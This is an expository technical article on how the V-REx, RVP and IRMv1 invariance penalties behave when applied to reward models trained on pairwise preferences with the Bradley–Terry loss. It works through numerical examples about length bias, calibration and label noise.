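# V-REx, Fishr and IRMv1 penalties for reward models trained on pairwise preferences

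## What is compared across preference datasets, and why?

V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr are penalties for training a model on data from several sources. Each adds a term to the training loss that grows when the model's errors, or the gradients of those errors, differ between sources. They were designed for ordinary prediction tasks, such as image classification. They can also be used for reward models, which learn from judgements about which of two responses is better, but pairwise data changes what each penalty measures.

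### Reward models and their labels

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the reward model on recorded preferences and then adjust a language model so that its responses receive high rewards. The second stage favours any response that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

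Each training record holds a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. The labels can have very different origins. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three preference datasets. In WebGPT (19,600 examples), human annotators compared long answers to open questions. In Stack (100,000 pairs), the label comes from the number of upvotes that two answers received on a technical question site. In RLCD (40,000 pairs), the label comes from prompt heuristics, such as an added instruction to be unhelpful, that deliberately make one response worse, so nobody judged the responses. Developers also merge collections. For instance, Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2 is a curated subset of public preference data and contains 77,000 pairs, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). Here, "source" means one preference dataset, or one origin of labels inside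 a merged dataset. It corresponds to an "environment" or "domain" in the literature on invariant learning.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Let a and b be two responses to the same prompt, with rewards r(a) and r(b). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two rewards into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

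The difference between the two rewards is the margin. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. If m is the margin of the response recorded as preferred, this loss is

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

with natural logarithms throughout. Suppose r(a) = 1.5 and r(b) = 0.5. The model then gives a a 73.1% chance of winning. If the label records a as preferred, m = 1 and the loss is 0.313. If it records b, m = −1 and the loss is 1.313. A reward model that scores all responses to a prompt alike has a margin of zero on every pair and a loss of log 2 = 0.693, whatever the labels are. This "null reward" is a useful reference point, since a model with a higher average loss does worse than one that expresses no preference.

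Adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so c(x) cancels from the margin, the difference between their rewards. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states that preference data therefore cannot determine absolute rewards, but do determine the difference between two rewards, which equals the log-odds of the preference. Comparing average rewards between two datasets with different prompts is then meaningless, because a model could add 50 to every reward in one of them without changing its predictions. A penalty on differences between sources has to use margins, or losses and gradients computed from them.

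The scale of the rewards, by contrast, does affect the loss. Doubling both rewards in the example above raises the margin from 1 to 2. The loss then falls from 0.313 to 0.127 if the label agrees with the model and rises from 1.313 to 2.127 if it does not.

The other symmetry concerns the order in which a pair is written. Let d be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, and let s be +1 if the label favours the first and −1 if it favours the second. The loss is log(1 + e^(−sd)). Swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both d and s, so the loss does not change. A developer can therefore write every pair with the preferred response first, which makes all the labels identical. This means a preference dataset has no class balance that could differ between sources, unlike a collection of photos for image classification, which can hold more cows than camels. Because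 d is a difference, a constant added by the last layer of a reward model cancels out and never receives a gradient, which matters for Fishr because it compares gradients.

Real labellers may not respect this symmetry. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention people who systematically favour the response on the left. A single reward function that scores each response separately cannot represent this bias, so it becomes error in the labels.

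### Source risk and pooled training

The source risk R_e is the average Bradley–Terry loss over the n_e pairs of source e:

R_e = (1/n_e) Σ ℓ(m_i).

Pooled training, usually called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average loss regardless of how the loss varies between sources. The average is defined in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced V-REx, averages over all examples, so each source counts in proportion to its size. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, take the plain mean of the source risks. Merging the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues would give Stack 63% of the weight under the first definition and a third under the second.

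Either version lets the model use any feature that predicts the labels. Response length is the best-documented case. Singhal and colleagues found that all three of their datasets favour longer answers only slightly, but the scores from reward models trained on them correlated strongly with length (0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD). The preference for longer responses varies across other datasets too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the chosen response in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data is on average 2.87 words longer than the rejected one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning responses to clinical questions are systematically longer, and that the extra length does not necessarily bring higher safety-critical quality.

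A small invented example shows why pooled training picks up such a feature. It has two sources of equal size, A and B. In every pair, one response is better and one is longer, possibly the same one. Labellers prefer the better response in 80% of pairs in both sources, and the longer one in 90% of pairs in A and 70% in B. Within each source, the two features are independent given the label. The reward models in this example add a bonus for being the better response, for being the longer one, or for both. The best bonus for a feature that agrees with 80% of the labels is the log-odds, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The last column of the table gives the risk in a new source where labellers prefer the longer response in only 30% of pairs but still prefer the better one in 80%.

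| Reward model | Risk in A | Risk in B | Mean of A and B | Risk in new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null reward | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Bonus for quality only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Bonus for length only | 0.362 | 0.639 | 0.500 | 1.194 |
| Bonus for both | 0.281 | 0.467 | 0.374 | 0.841 |

The model with both bonuses has the lowest mean risk that these two features allow, so pooled training will find it. It does better than the quality-only model in both A and B, but worse than the null reward in the new source. Quality and length each agree with 80% of the labels when the two sources are merged, and the quality-only and length-only models have the same mean risk, so the pooled data can't distinguish them. They differ in their risks on the separate sources, which are 0.500 and 0.500 for quality and 0.362 and 0.639 for length.

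Singhal and colleagues tried to remove length bias directly by balancing the training pairs so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation barely changed. More recent reward models are trained on data curated against verbosity, and some of them penalise length too heavily. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models concise and padded versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words, and checked how often each version beat an incorrect answer. All five models showed a significant length effect. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised padding enough to prefer concise wrong answers to padded correct ones.

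Such remedies also require someone to name the unwanted feature beforehand. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that annotations of these features are often hard to get for preference data. The three penalties need only a record of which dataset each pair came from, which is usually much easier to get.

### Relations that hold in every source

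Invariant learning assumes that a relation found in every available source is more likely to hold in a new one than a relation whose strength varies. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows. Suppose 80% of the cows in one collection stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which is a reason to discard it. The paper argues that the animal's shape identifies a cow in both collections. Shuffling the collections together, which is common practice, destroys the information needed to distinguish the stable relation from the varying one. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) makes the same point about text. A language model trained on endless repetitions of the claim that Berlin is the capital of France will reproduce it, whereas a person would want to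 hear it from newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias before believing it.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives a causal argument for this preference. The probability of an outcome given its direct causes stays the same across environments, as long as the environments do not differ in how the outcome itself comes about. If accuracy causes people to prefer a response, its effect on the label should stay the same when the prompts are new or the responses come from another language model.

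The condition is demanding for preference data because the labels are the outcome, and datasets differ in who or what produced them. Labels from one source may be noisier than those from another, a case that needs separate treatment. Tastes may also differ. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics and like detailed, jargon-heavy answers, and lay users who do neither. A dataset from the experts would reward detail more than one from the lay users, and neither group's preference would be a mistake. Similarly, Singhal and colleagues grant that an answer's length may reflect how informative it is.

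An invariant feature is a property of responses whose relation to the preference is the same in every source. A spurious feature predicts the recorded preference but is not what the reward model is meant to measure. Invariance can be tested on data, whereas whether a feature is spurious depends on what the developer wants. Invariant learning assumes that spurious features will vary between sources and the wanted ones will not, and either part of this assumption can be wrong. If all sources reward length equally, length is both spurious and invariant, and no comparison between them will expose it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same limit for individual labellers, in that a spurious factor they all take into account is indistinguishable from a genuine one. WebGPT, Stack and RLCD have all been found to lean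 towards longer answers, so comparing them can expose this bias only if its size differs enough between them.

Invariance alone is also not enough. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that a predictor using no features is perfectly invariant but of little use. The pairwise equivalent is the null reward, which scores every response the same and so has a risk of log 2 ≈ 0.693 in every source. Each method therefore keeps the average loss in its objective and adds the comparison between sources as a penalty.

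### The penalties and the common objective

The three methods compare different quantities across sources. V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises the variance of risk across sources, which pushes the model towards equal loss in each. IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimisation, penalises a source if multiplying all rewards by a common factor slightly above or below 1 would lower its risk. This pushes the model towards a reward scale that is optimal in every source. Fishr computes the gradient of the loss for each pair and penalises differences between sources in the variance of those gradients.

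With K sources, all three fit one objective:

J = (1/K) Σ_e R_e + λ · (1/K) Σ_e P_e.

P_e is source e's contribution to the penalty, and both sums run over the sources. The penalty weight λ controls how strongly training favours agreement between sources over low average loss. Setting λ = 0 gives pooled training with equal weight for each source. The worked examples in later sections minimise this J.

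Published values of λ do not transfer directly between papers, because some papers sum over sources and others average. Ramé and colleagues average both the risks and the penalty, as J does. Arjovsky and colleagues sum both, which multiplies the whole objective by K but does not change the meaning of λ. The V-REx paper adds β times the variance to the sum of the risks, so its β corresponds to Kλ. With five sources, for example, β = 10 means λ = 2. Ramé and colleagues describe V-REx with two sources as a penalty on the squared difference of the risks, which is four times their variance about the mean. A coefficient of 1 on that squared difference, added to the mean risk, therefore equals λ = 4 in J.

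## How does V-REx equalise losses across datasets?

V-REx developed out of methods that minimise a model's worst-case loss. Pooled training can leave one source with a high risk as long as the other sources keep the average down. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the largest source risk instead:

minimise max_e R_e.

This also protects against every mixture of the sources, because the risk on a mixture is an average of the source risks, so it cannot exceed the largest one. It does not protect against a new dataset that differs from the sources more than they differ from each other.

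### Extrapolating beyond the sources

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* extends GroupDRO to such datasets. Its method, minimax risk extrapolation (minimax REx), gives each source a weight q_e. The weights must sum to 1, but each may fall as low as −α. Training minimises Σ q_e R_e for the worst possible choice of weights. That choice puts −α on every source except the one with the highest risk, which takes the remainder, so the objective becomes

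(1 + Kα) max_e R_e − α Σ_e R_e.

Setting α = 0 gives GroupDRO, and α = −1/K gives the plain mean. As α grows, the objective penalises differences in risk more heavily, and as α approaches infinity, it stays finite only for models with equal risks across datasets.

Negative weights on existing sources of preference data can describe a new source. In the previous section's invented example, the longer response wins 90% of pairs in source A and 70% in source B. Weights of −2 on A and 3 on B describe a dataset in which it wins 3 × 70% − 2 × 90% = 30% of pairs, which is the new source in that example. Risks combine in the same way. The reward model with bonuses for both quality and length had risks of 0.281 in A and 0.467 in B, so its extrapolated risk is 3 × 0.467 − 2 × 0.281 ≈ 0.84. The quality-only model had a risk of 0.500 everywhere. GroupDRO favours the model that uses length because its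 higher risk, 0.467, is still below 0.500, whereas minimax REx with α = 2 favours the quality-only model because 0.500 is below 0.84.

Weights of −5 and 6 would describe a dataset in which the longer response wins −30% of the time, which is impossible. The paper allows these negative probabilities and leaves open how they affect the solutions found in training.

### From the worst case to the variance

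With two sources, minimax REx adds (½ + α)|R_1 − R_2| to the mean risk. V-REx squares the difference instead. For any number of sources, its penalty is the variance of the risks,

V = (1/K) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)²,

where R̄ is the mean risk. The common objective is then J = R̄ + λV. The paper reports that this version was simpler, more stable and more effective than minimax REx, and suggests that smoother gradients are the reason. An absolute difference pulls equally hard however small the gap is, and the pull flips direction abruptly when the two risks change order. A squared difference pulls less and less as the gap closes.

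To find the gradient of J, first differentiate it with respect to one source risk:

∂J/∂R_e = 1/K + (2λ/K)(R_e − R̄) − (2λ/K²) Σ_j (R_j − R̄).

The last term comes from the effect of R_e on the mean. It is zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. By the chain rule,

∇J = (1/K) Σ_e w_e ∇R_e, with w_e = 1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄).

V-REx therefore amounts to training on the source risks with weights that change as the risks change. The weights always average 1.

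Suppose three sources have risks of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and λ = 5. The mean risk is 0.55, and the V-REx weights are −0.5, 1 and 2.5. The table compares these weights with those under the other objectives, scaled so that each row also averages 1.

| Objective | Source with risk 0.40 | Source with risk 0.55 | Source with risk 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GroupDRO | 0 | 0 | 3 |
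| Minimax REx, α = 1/6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| V-REx, λ = 5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

A source's weight turns negative when its risk is more than 1/(2λ) (here 0.1) below the mean. Gradient descent on J then increases that source's risk. Minimax REx also gives a negative weight to the source with risk 0.55, while V-REx gives it a positive weight.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, derive the same weights and say that every source with below-average risk has a negative weight. This is nearly right for the values of λ they have in mind, above 100, where the threshold for a negative weight is less than 0.005 below the mean risk. At λ = 5 and a mean risk of 0.55, a source with a risk of 0.50 would still have a positive weight of 0.5.

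Qiao and Low view the reversal as unlearning. Memorising a wrong label lowers the risk only in the source that contains it. Once that source's risk falls far enough below the average, V-REx raises it again, and they hypothesise that the model keeps only features that are useful in every source. But the weight depends only on a source's average loss, so V-REx will also reverse genuine learning if it lowers one source's risk much more than the others'.

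The sources can have unequal weights. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) extends V-REx to compute the mean and variance of the losses using any set of probabilities over sources. If the easiest source in the example has a weight of 60% and the other two have 20% each, the mean falls to 0.49 and the factor 1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄) for the easiest source rises from −0.5 to 0.1, so training no longer reverses that source's gradient.

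### What reversal does to a reward model

The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), so a gradient step changes the margin of a pair in source e by an amount proportional to w_e σ(−m). A positive weight raises the reward of the response recorded as preferred relative to the other response, and a negative weight lowers it.

At a weight of −0.5, a pair with a margin of 2 gets a push of −0.06, and a pair with a margin of −2 gets −0.44. The reversal is strongest on pairs that the reward model already ranks against the label. In normal training, the factor σ(−m) makes updates larger on misranked pairs and shrinks as the model corrects them. When the weight is negative, the factor grows as the margin falls, and the push stops only when the source's risk has risen enough to bring its weight back to zero. These figures assume each margin can change independently.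 In a real reward model the sources share parameters, so an update for one source can also change margins in the others.

Suppose all pairs within a source had the same margin. Risks of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70 would then correspond to margins of 0.71, 0.31 and −0.01. Raising the easiest source's risk to the mean of 0.55 would cut its margin from 0.71 to 0.31 and lower the probability the model gives to the recorded choice from 67% to 58%.

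A reward model can also equalise its risks by giving every response the same reward. This null reward has J = 0.693 whatever λ is. In the three-source example, the variance is 0.015, so J = 0.55 + 0.015λ, which is 0.625 at λ = 5 and passes 0.693 at λ ≈ 9.5. Beyond that point the null reward has a lower J than the model in the example, although some other model may have a lower J than both.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes a search over much larger penalty weights, from 100 to 1,000,000, which correspond to λ between 50 and 500,000 with its two training sources. The search used variants of Colored MNIST, an image dataset in which the colour of a digit predicts the training label better than its shape does. The timing of the penalty mattered a great deal. It pushed the network towards a constant prediction if applied before the network had learned any predictive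 features, and it had little effect once the network had memorised the training data, because all the risks were then close to zero. The best results came from raising the penalty weight after about 100 passes through the data. The paper notes that this advice comes from observing Colored MNIST runs and needs testing on another task.

### When a good reward model has unequal risks

V-REx assumes that the right reward model has the same risk in every source. The V-REx paper proves that equal risks identify the causal predictor under three conditions: the model observes all the causes of the outcome, the sources differ only through interventions on the inputs, and the outcome is equally hard to predict for every input. The general proof also requires equal risks across all possible interventions. For linear models with squared error, three different interventions on each input variable are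 enough, but the number of sources needed still grows with the number of variables, so a developer with a handful of preference datasets has far too few.

The condition of equal difficulty fails under the Bradley–Terry model itself. Even the true reward model has an expected loss of 0.693 on a pair of responses whose true margin is 0, compared with 0.582 for a margin of 1 and 0.191 for a margin of 3. Two sources with the same labellers and standards can therefore have different risks because one pairs responses of similar quality.

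If every pair in source C has a true margin of 1 and every pair in source D has a true margin of 3, the true reward model gives C a weight of 2.96 and D a weight of −0.96 at λ = 5. With unlimited data, the gradients of both source risks are zero at this model, so training that started there would not change it. But the model is not a minimum of J, because slightly raising the risk in D alone lowers J. If the model can set one margin for each source, J is lowest when the risk in D has risen to 0.382, which is 0.2 below the risk in C. Training that starts from margins near zero stops at a margin of 1 in C and 0.91 in D, so the clear-cut pairs end up with a smaller margin than the close ones. The model then gives the better response in D a 71% chance of winning, although labellers choose it 95% of the time. A margin of about 8 in D would give the same J through overconfidence.

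Labellers can also cause this difference in risk. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model in which a number β measures how closely an annotator's choices follow the underlying reward. If β multiplies the margin, then pairs with a true margin of 1 produce the risk of source C when β = 1 and that of source D when β = 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fatigue, task instructions and expertise as further influences on labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotation errors are more common in close pairs, where the recorded preference is slight. A source with more wrong labels has a higher noise floor, and V-REx penalises the resulting difference in risk like any other.

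Differences in taste, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists separately from label noise, have a similar effect. If a source mixes users with different tastes and the reward model cannot distinguish between them, the model's risk on that source will stay higher than on a source where users agree.

Giving hard prompts extra weight can help or harm a reward model. The model may have a high risk on advanced mathematics because it has not yet learned to recognise a correct proof. Extra weight on that source could help, and robustness to changes in the mix of inputs is one of the stated aims of risk extrapolation. But if the labellers could not judge the proofs either, extra weight cannot lower the risk, and V-REx can equalise the losses only by making the model worse on other datasets. V-REx cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the average loss on each dataset.

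Equal risks do not guarantee good features. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) trained models on Colored MNIST with an objective that kept the risks equal while raising them. The resulting models predicted from colour rather than digit shape. The mean risk in the V-REx objective J guards against such models, but a very large penalty weight λ weakens its influence.

### Risk Variance Penalization

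Xie and colleagues also proposed a small change to the penalty. Risk Variance Penalization (RVP) uses the standard deviation of the source risks, s = √V, in place of the variance:

J_RVP = R̄ + λs.

Their reason was that V-REx, unlike minimax REx, does not follow from a worst-case problem. RVP does. Let the weights q_e sum to 1 and lie within a distance r of equal weighting, with negative values allowed. The weighted risk is

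Σ_e q_e R_e = R̄ + Σ_e (q_e − 1/K)(R_e − R̄),

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the last sum is at most r√K · s. The worst case is therefore R̄ + λs with λ = r√K, so λ measures how far from equal weighting the worst case may go. With two sources this is the same as minimax REx with λ = 1 + 2α. With more than two, the methods generally distribute the weights differently.

Differentiating the standard deviation gives source e the weight

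w_e = 1 + λ(R_e − R̄)/s.

The RVP formula divides each deviation by s, the current spread of the risks. In the three-source example, s = 0.122, and λ = 1.22 reproduces the V-REx weights of −0.5, 1 and 2.5. If the risks move closer, to 0.535, 0.55 and 0.565, the V-REx weights become 0.85, 1 and 1.15, but the RVP weights do not change. RVP keeps giving the easiest source a negative weight until the risks are exactly equal, where s = 0 and the gradient is undefined. It therefore responds as strongly to tiny gaps as to large ones, even when the tiny gaps come from sampling error.

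One advantage of RVP is that it never gives a source a negative weight if λ is at most 1/√(K − 1), or 0.71 for three sources. This is because no source's loss can lie more than √(K − 1) standard deviations below the mean. With V-REx, a wide enough gap in losses produces a negative weight at any positive λ.

Xie and colleagues suggest setting λ to a quantile of the normal distribution divided by √K. For three sources and the 97.5% quantile, λ = 1.96/√3 ≈ 1.13. If the sources are a random sample from a larger population, J_RVP then exceeds the mean risk over that population with a probability of about 97.5%. This argument assumes many sources, exactly known source risks and a model fixed in advance, and none of these assumptions holds for a reward model trained on three preference datasets. The guarantee also concerns average loss on new sources, which can be low even if the model relies on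 length. Because 1.13 is above the limit of 0.71, training can still push up the loss on the easiest source.

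## What does the IRMv1 penalty require of a reward model?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires the same predictor to be the best one in every source, but it allows losses to differ between sources.

### One predictor for every source

IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w, which turns the features into an output. In a reward model, Φ could be the network up to its last layer and w the last layer. Arjovsky and colleagues look for the Φ and w with the lowest total risk, on the condition that w is optimal in every source at once:

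minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v∘Φ) for every source e.

If w can be any function, the condition requires that, among pairs with the same features, labellers prefer the first response equally often in every source. In the first section's invented example, a representation that records only length fails, because the longer response wins 90% of pairs in source A and 70% in source B. A representation that records only quality passes, because the better response wins 80% of pairs in both sources.

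This problem has two levels. The outer level is the search for Φ, and each constraint inside it requires finding the best predictor for one source. Because that predictor changes whenever Φ does, a developer would have to refit the last layer on every source after each update to the network.

Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalising the distance between w and each source's best predictor. For linear regression, this distance jumps at exactly the representation they wanted. If Φ shrinks an unwanted feature almost to zero, the best predictor can restore it with a huge coefficient, unless the feature is exactly zero. They therefore penalised the gradient of the source risk with respect to w instead, which is zero at the best predictor and changes smoothly around it.

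If w can vary, dividing all features by 10 and multiplying w by 10 makes the gradient ten times smaller without changing any reward. Fixing w prevents this, and the paper proves that for linear predictors, fixing it at the single number 1 is enough. In the resulting method, IRMv1, the whole network becomes the representation, and w is a dummy multiplier on its output that training never changes. The penalty for source e is the squared derivative of that source's risk with respect to w, taken at w = 1.

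### The pairwise form

Multiplying all rewards by w multiplies every margin by w. Let d be the reward of the first response minus that of the second, and let z be 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to w, at w = 1, is (σ(d) − z)d. Averaging over the pairs of a source gives

G_e = E_e[(σ(d) − z)d], and the penalty is P_e = G_e².

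Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of d and changes z to 1 − z, so the product stays the same. We can therefore write the gradient using m, the margin of the response recorded as preferred, as G_e = −E_e[m σ(−m)].

The multiplier acts as an inverse temperature. Values above 1 push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, and values below 1 pull them towards 50%. The source risk is convex in w, so G_e = 0 means that no other multiplier would give a lower risk in that source. A positive G_e means the rewards are too spread out for the source's labels, and a negative G_e means they are too close together.

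In the invented example, the quality-only reward model has a bonus of 1.386 and gives the better response an 80% chance of winning. This matches the labels in both sources, so the penalty is zero. The length-only model gives the longer response the same 80% chance, which is too low for source A and too high for source B. Its G_e is −0.139 in A and 0.139 in B, and the penalty is 0.019. The best length bonus would be 2.197 in A and 0.847 in B, so no single non-zero bonus is best for both sources.

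The null reward also has a penalty of zero, since all its margins are zero. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that when one class is more common than the other, a null model can have zero penalty without being invariant, because a nonzero constant prediction would do better. This imbalance does not arise in preference data, so the null reward is invariant, and only the mean risk in J counts against it.

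### Calibration of the reward scale

A reward model is calibrated on a source if its probabilities match the labellers' choices at every margin, so that E_e[z | d] = σ(d). *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) shows that invariant classifiers correspond to classifiers calibrated in every domain. Calibration makes E_e[(σ(d) − z)h(d)] zero for every function h, but the IRMv1 penalty requires this only for h(d) = d.

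Errors at different margins can therefore cancel. Suppose half the pairs in a source have a margin of 1 and half have a margin of 3, so the model predicts that the higher-scored response wins 73.1% and 95.3% of the time. If labellers actually choose it in 88.9% and 90% of these pairs, the model's predicted probability is too low for the first half and too high for the second, but G_e is zero.

Full calibration requires a given margin to mean the same probability in every source. IRMv1 only requires E_e[zd] = E_e[σ(d)d] within each source e, and the right-hand side depends on how the margins d are distributed in that source. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) calls this a fundamental flaw.

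The penalty can still improve calibration in practice. On Colored MNIST, *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found that a larger IRMv1 penalty improved calibration in an environment not used for training, where a model trained on the pooled data was poorly calibrated.

Each source also contributes only one equation, G_e = 0, however many parameters the reward model has, so three preference datasets give three equations. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over to new environments for linear models, but their proof requires more environments as the number of parameters grows. They could not prove a nonlinear version, although two environments were often enough in their experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a solution using only non-invariant features can satisfy the constraints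 and have a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

### Unequal risks with the same scale

In the previous section's sources C and D, the true margins are 1 and 3. V-REx moved training away from the true reward model because that model's risks differ between the two sources. Under IRMv1, the true model has G_e = 0 in both sources and the lowest possible mean risk, so it minimises J for every λ.

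The result changes if the sources differ in their labellers instead of their pairs. Suppose all pairs in both sources have a true margin of 1, but the labellers in D choose as if it were 3. The best multiplier for the true rewards is then 1 in C and 3 in D, and IRMv1 penalises any non-zero multiplier shared by both. Arjovsky and colleagues let the noise in the outcome vary between environments because it does not change the best prediction under squared error. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, however, noisier labels make the best margins smaller, so sources with different flip rates have different best scales.

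Allowing unequal risks also has a drawback. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case with two invariant predictors, one with the same risk everywhere and one whose risk varies. IRM chooses the second if it does better on the training sources, even though its risk is higher in the worst new environment.

### Why large margins escape the penalty

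For a source with a single pair, the penalty is m²σ(−m)².

| Margin m | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3.103 | 0.534 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

For positive margins, the penalty peaks at m ≈ 1.28, where mσ(m) = 1, and then falls towards zero as m grows, so it is non-convex. It pushes margins between 0 and 1.28 down towards zero and margins above 1.28 up without limit.

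If the reward model ranks every pair in a source as the labels do, a larger multiplier would always lower the risk, so the gradient G_e is never exactly zero, but it becomes negligible as the margins grow. With a margin of 10 on every pair, the penalty P_e is about 0.0000002. A model that has memorised its training labels therefore has almost no penalty. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that when each environment had too little data, IRMv1 penalties were close to zero even though the models were not invariant.

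Qiao and Low describe the effect on training by writing the IRMv1 gradient as the ordinary gradient times a coefficient. For a pair with margin m, their coefficient becomes

1 − 2λ m σ(−m)(1 − mσ(m)).

At λ = 5, the coefficient is negative for margins between 0.27 and 0.87. A margin that starts at zero therefore stops growing at 0.27, where the model gives the recorded choice a 57% chance, while one that starts above 0.87 keeps growing. Qiao and Low argue that strong regularisation, with λ above 100, generally keeps the model from becoming overconfident on training examples. At λ = 100, the coefficient is negative for margins between 0.01 and 1.26, but no value of λ extends this range beyond 1.28.

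Their identity holds for one example in one environment. With many pairs, the penalty squares the average derivative of the source, so the pairs affect each other. (For the same reason, squaring the average of a small batch tends to overestimate the penalty.) Differentiating P_e with respect to the margin of pair i gives the coefficient

1 + 2λG_e(1 − m_i σ(m_i)).

When G_e = 0, every pair has a coefficient of 1, as in pooled training. The table gives the coefficients at λ = 5 for two other values of G_e.

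| | m = −1 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G_e = −0.1 (rewards too close together) | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
| G_e = 0.1 (rewards too spread out) | 2.27 | 1.27 | −0.86 |

V-REx weights all pairs in a source equally, whereas IRMv1 weights each pair according to its margin. In the second row, training lowers the most confident margins, as expected when the scale is too large. The first row shows a less desirable effect, since training pushes a misranked pair further from its label. Worsening a mistake reduces the benefit of a larger multiplier, so the model can bring G_e to zero by getting some pairs more wrong instead of spreading its rewards further apart. As with V-REx, these coefficients are based on the assumption that margins can move independently.

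### A reward model that passes the test and still uses length

Kamath and colleagues show that a model can satisfy the IRMv1 condition in every training environment without being invariant. They simplify Colored MNIST to two binary features, one that agrees with the label equally often in every environment and one whose agreement varies. In their main example, which uses squared error, the first feature agrees with 90% of labels, and the second agrees with 80% in one training environment and 75% in the other. The best predictor that satisfies the IRMv1 condition relies more on the second feature than a predictor trained on the pooled data does. In an environment where the second feature agrees with 10% of labels, the IRMv1 predictor has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the pooled predictor and 0.18 for the invariant one.

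The problem also arises with pairwise preferences. The paper's appendix gives a version with logistic loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss. The predictors in this version change sign when both features do, just as the difference between two rewards changes sign when the responses swap places. The first feature can therefore represent which response is better, and the second which is longer.

In this version, labellers prefer the better response in 95% of pairs in both sources, and the longer one in 90% of pairs in A and 80% in B. Kamath and colleagues find a solution with a margin of 4.98 when the better response is also longer and 0.90 when it is shorter, which is equivalent to a quality bonus of 2.94 and a length bonus of 2.04. The table compares this solution with other reward models, including their risk in a new source where labellers prefer the longer response in only 30% of pairs.

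| Reward model | Quality bonus | Length bonus | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk in new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.94 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Pooled training | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.362 |
| Solution with zero IRMv1 penalty | 2.94 | 2.04 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.421 |

The quality-only model also has zero penalty, but its mean risk is higher, so a very large λ leads to the model with the length bonus of 2.04. This model has zero penalty because its errors cancel within each source. In source B, when the better response is also longer, the model gives it a 99.3% chance of winning, but the true figure is 98.7%. When the better response is shorter, the model gives it a 71% chance, but labellers choose it 83% of the time. In source A, both errors have the opposite sign. A test of full calibration would detect all four errors.

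Adding more sources of the same kind does not help. G_e changes linearly with the share of pairs in which the longer response is preferred, so a reward model with G_e = 0 at two different shares has G_e = 0 at all of them. A moderate λ does not help either, because the pooled model's penalty is only about 0.000004. The penalty has little effect until λ reaches several hundred, and then it increases the length bonus.

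This failure requires fairly clean labels. If quality agrees with a share p of the labels, the two equations have the extra solution only when (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)) > 2, which means p must be above 91.7%. Kamath and colleagues give a slightly stricter limit of 92.3%. In the first section's example, where p is 80%, the null reward and the quality-only model are the only combinations of the two bonuses with zero penalty. But with more features than sources, there are too few equations to rule out other solutions.

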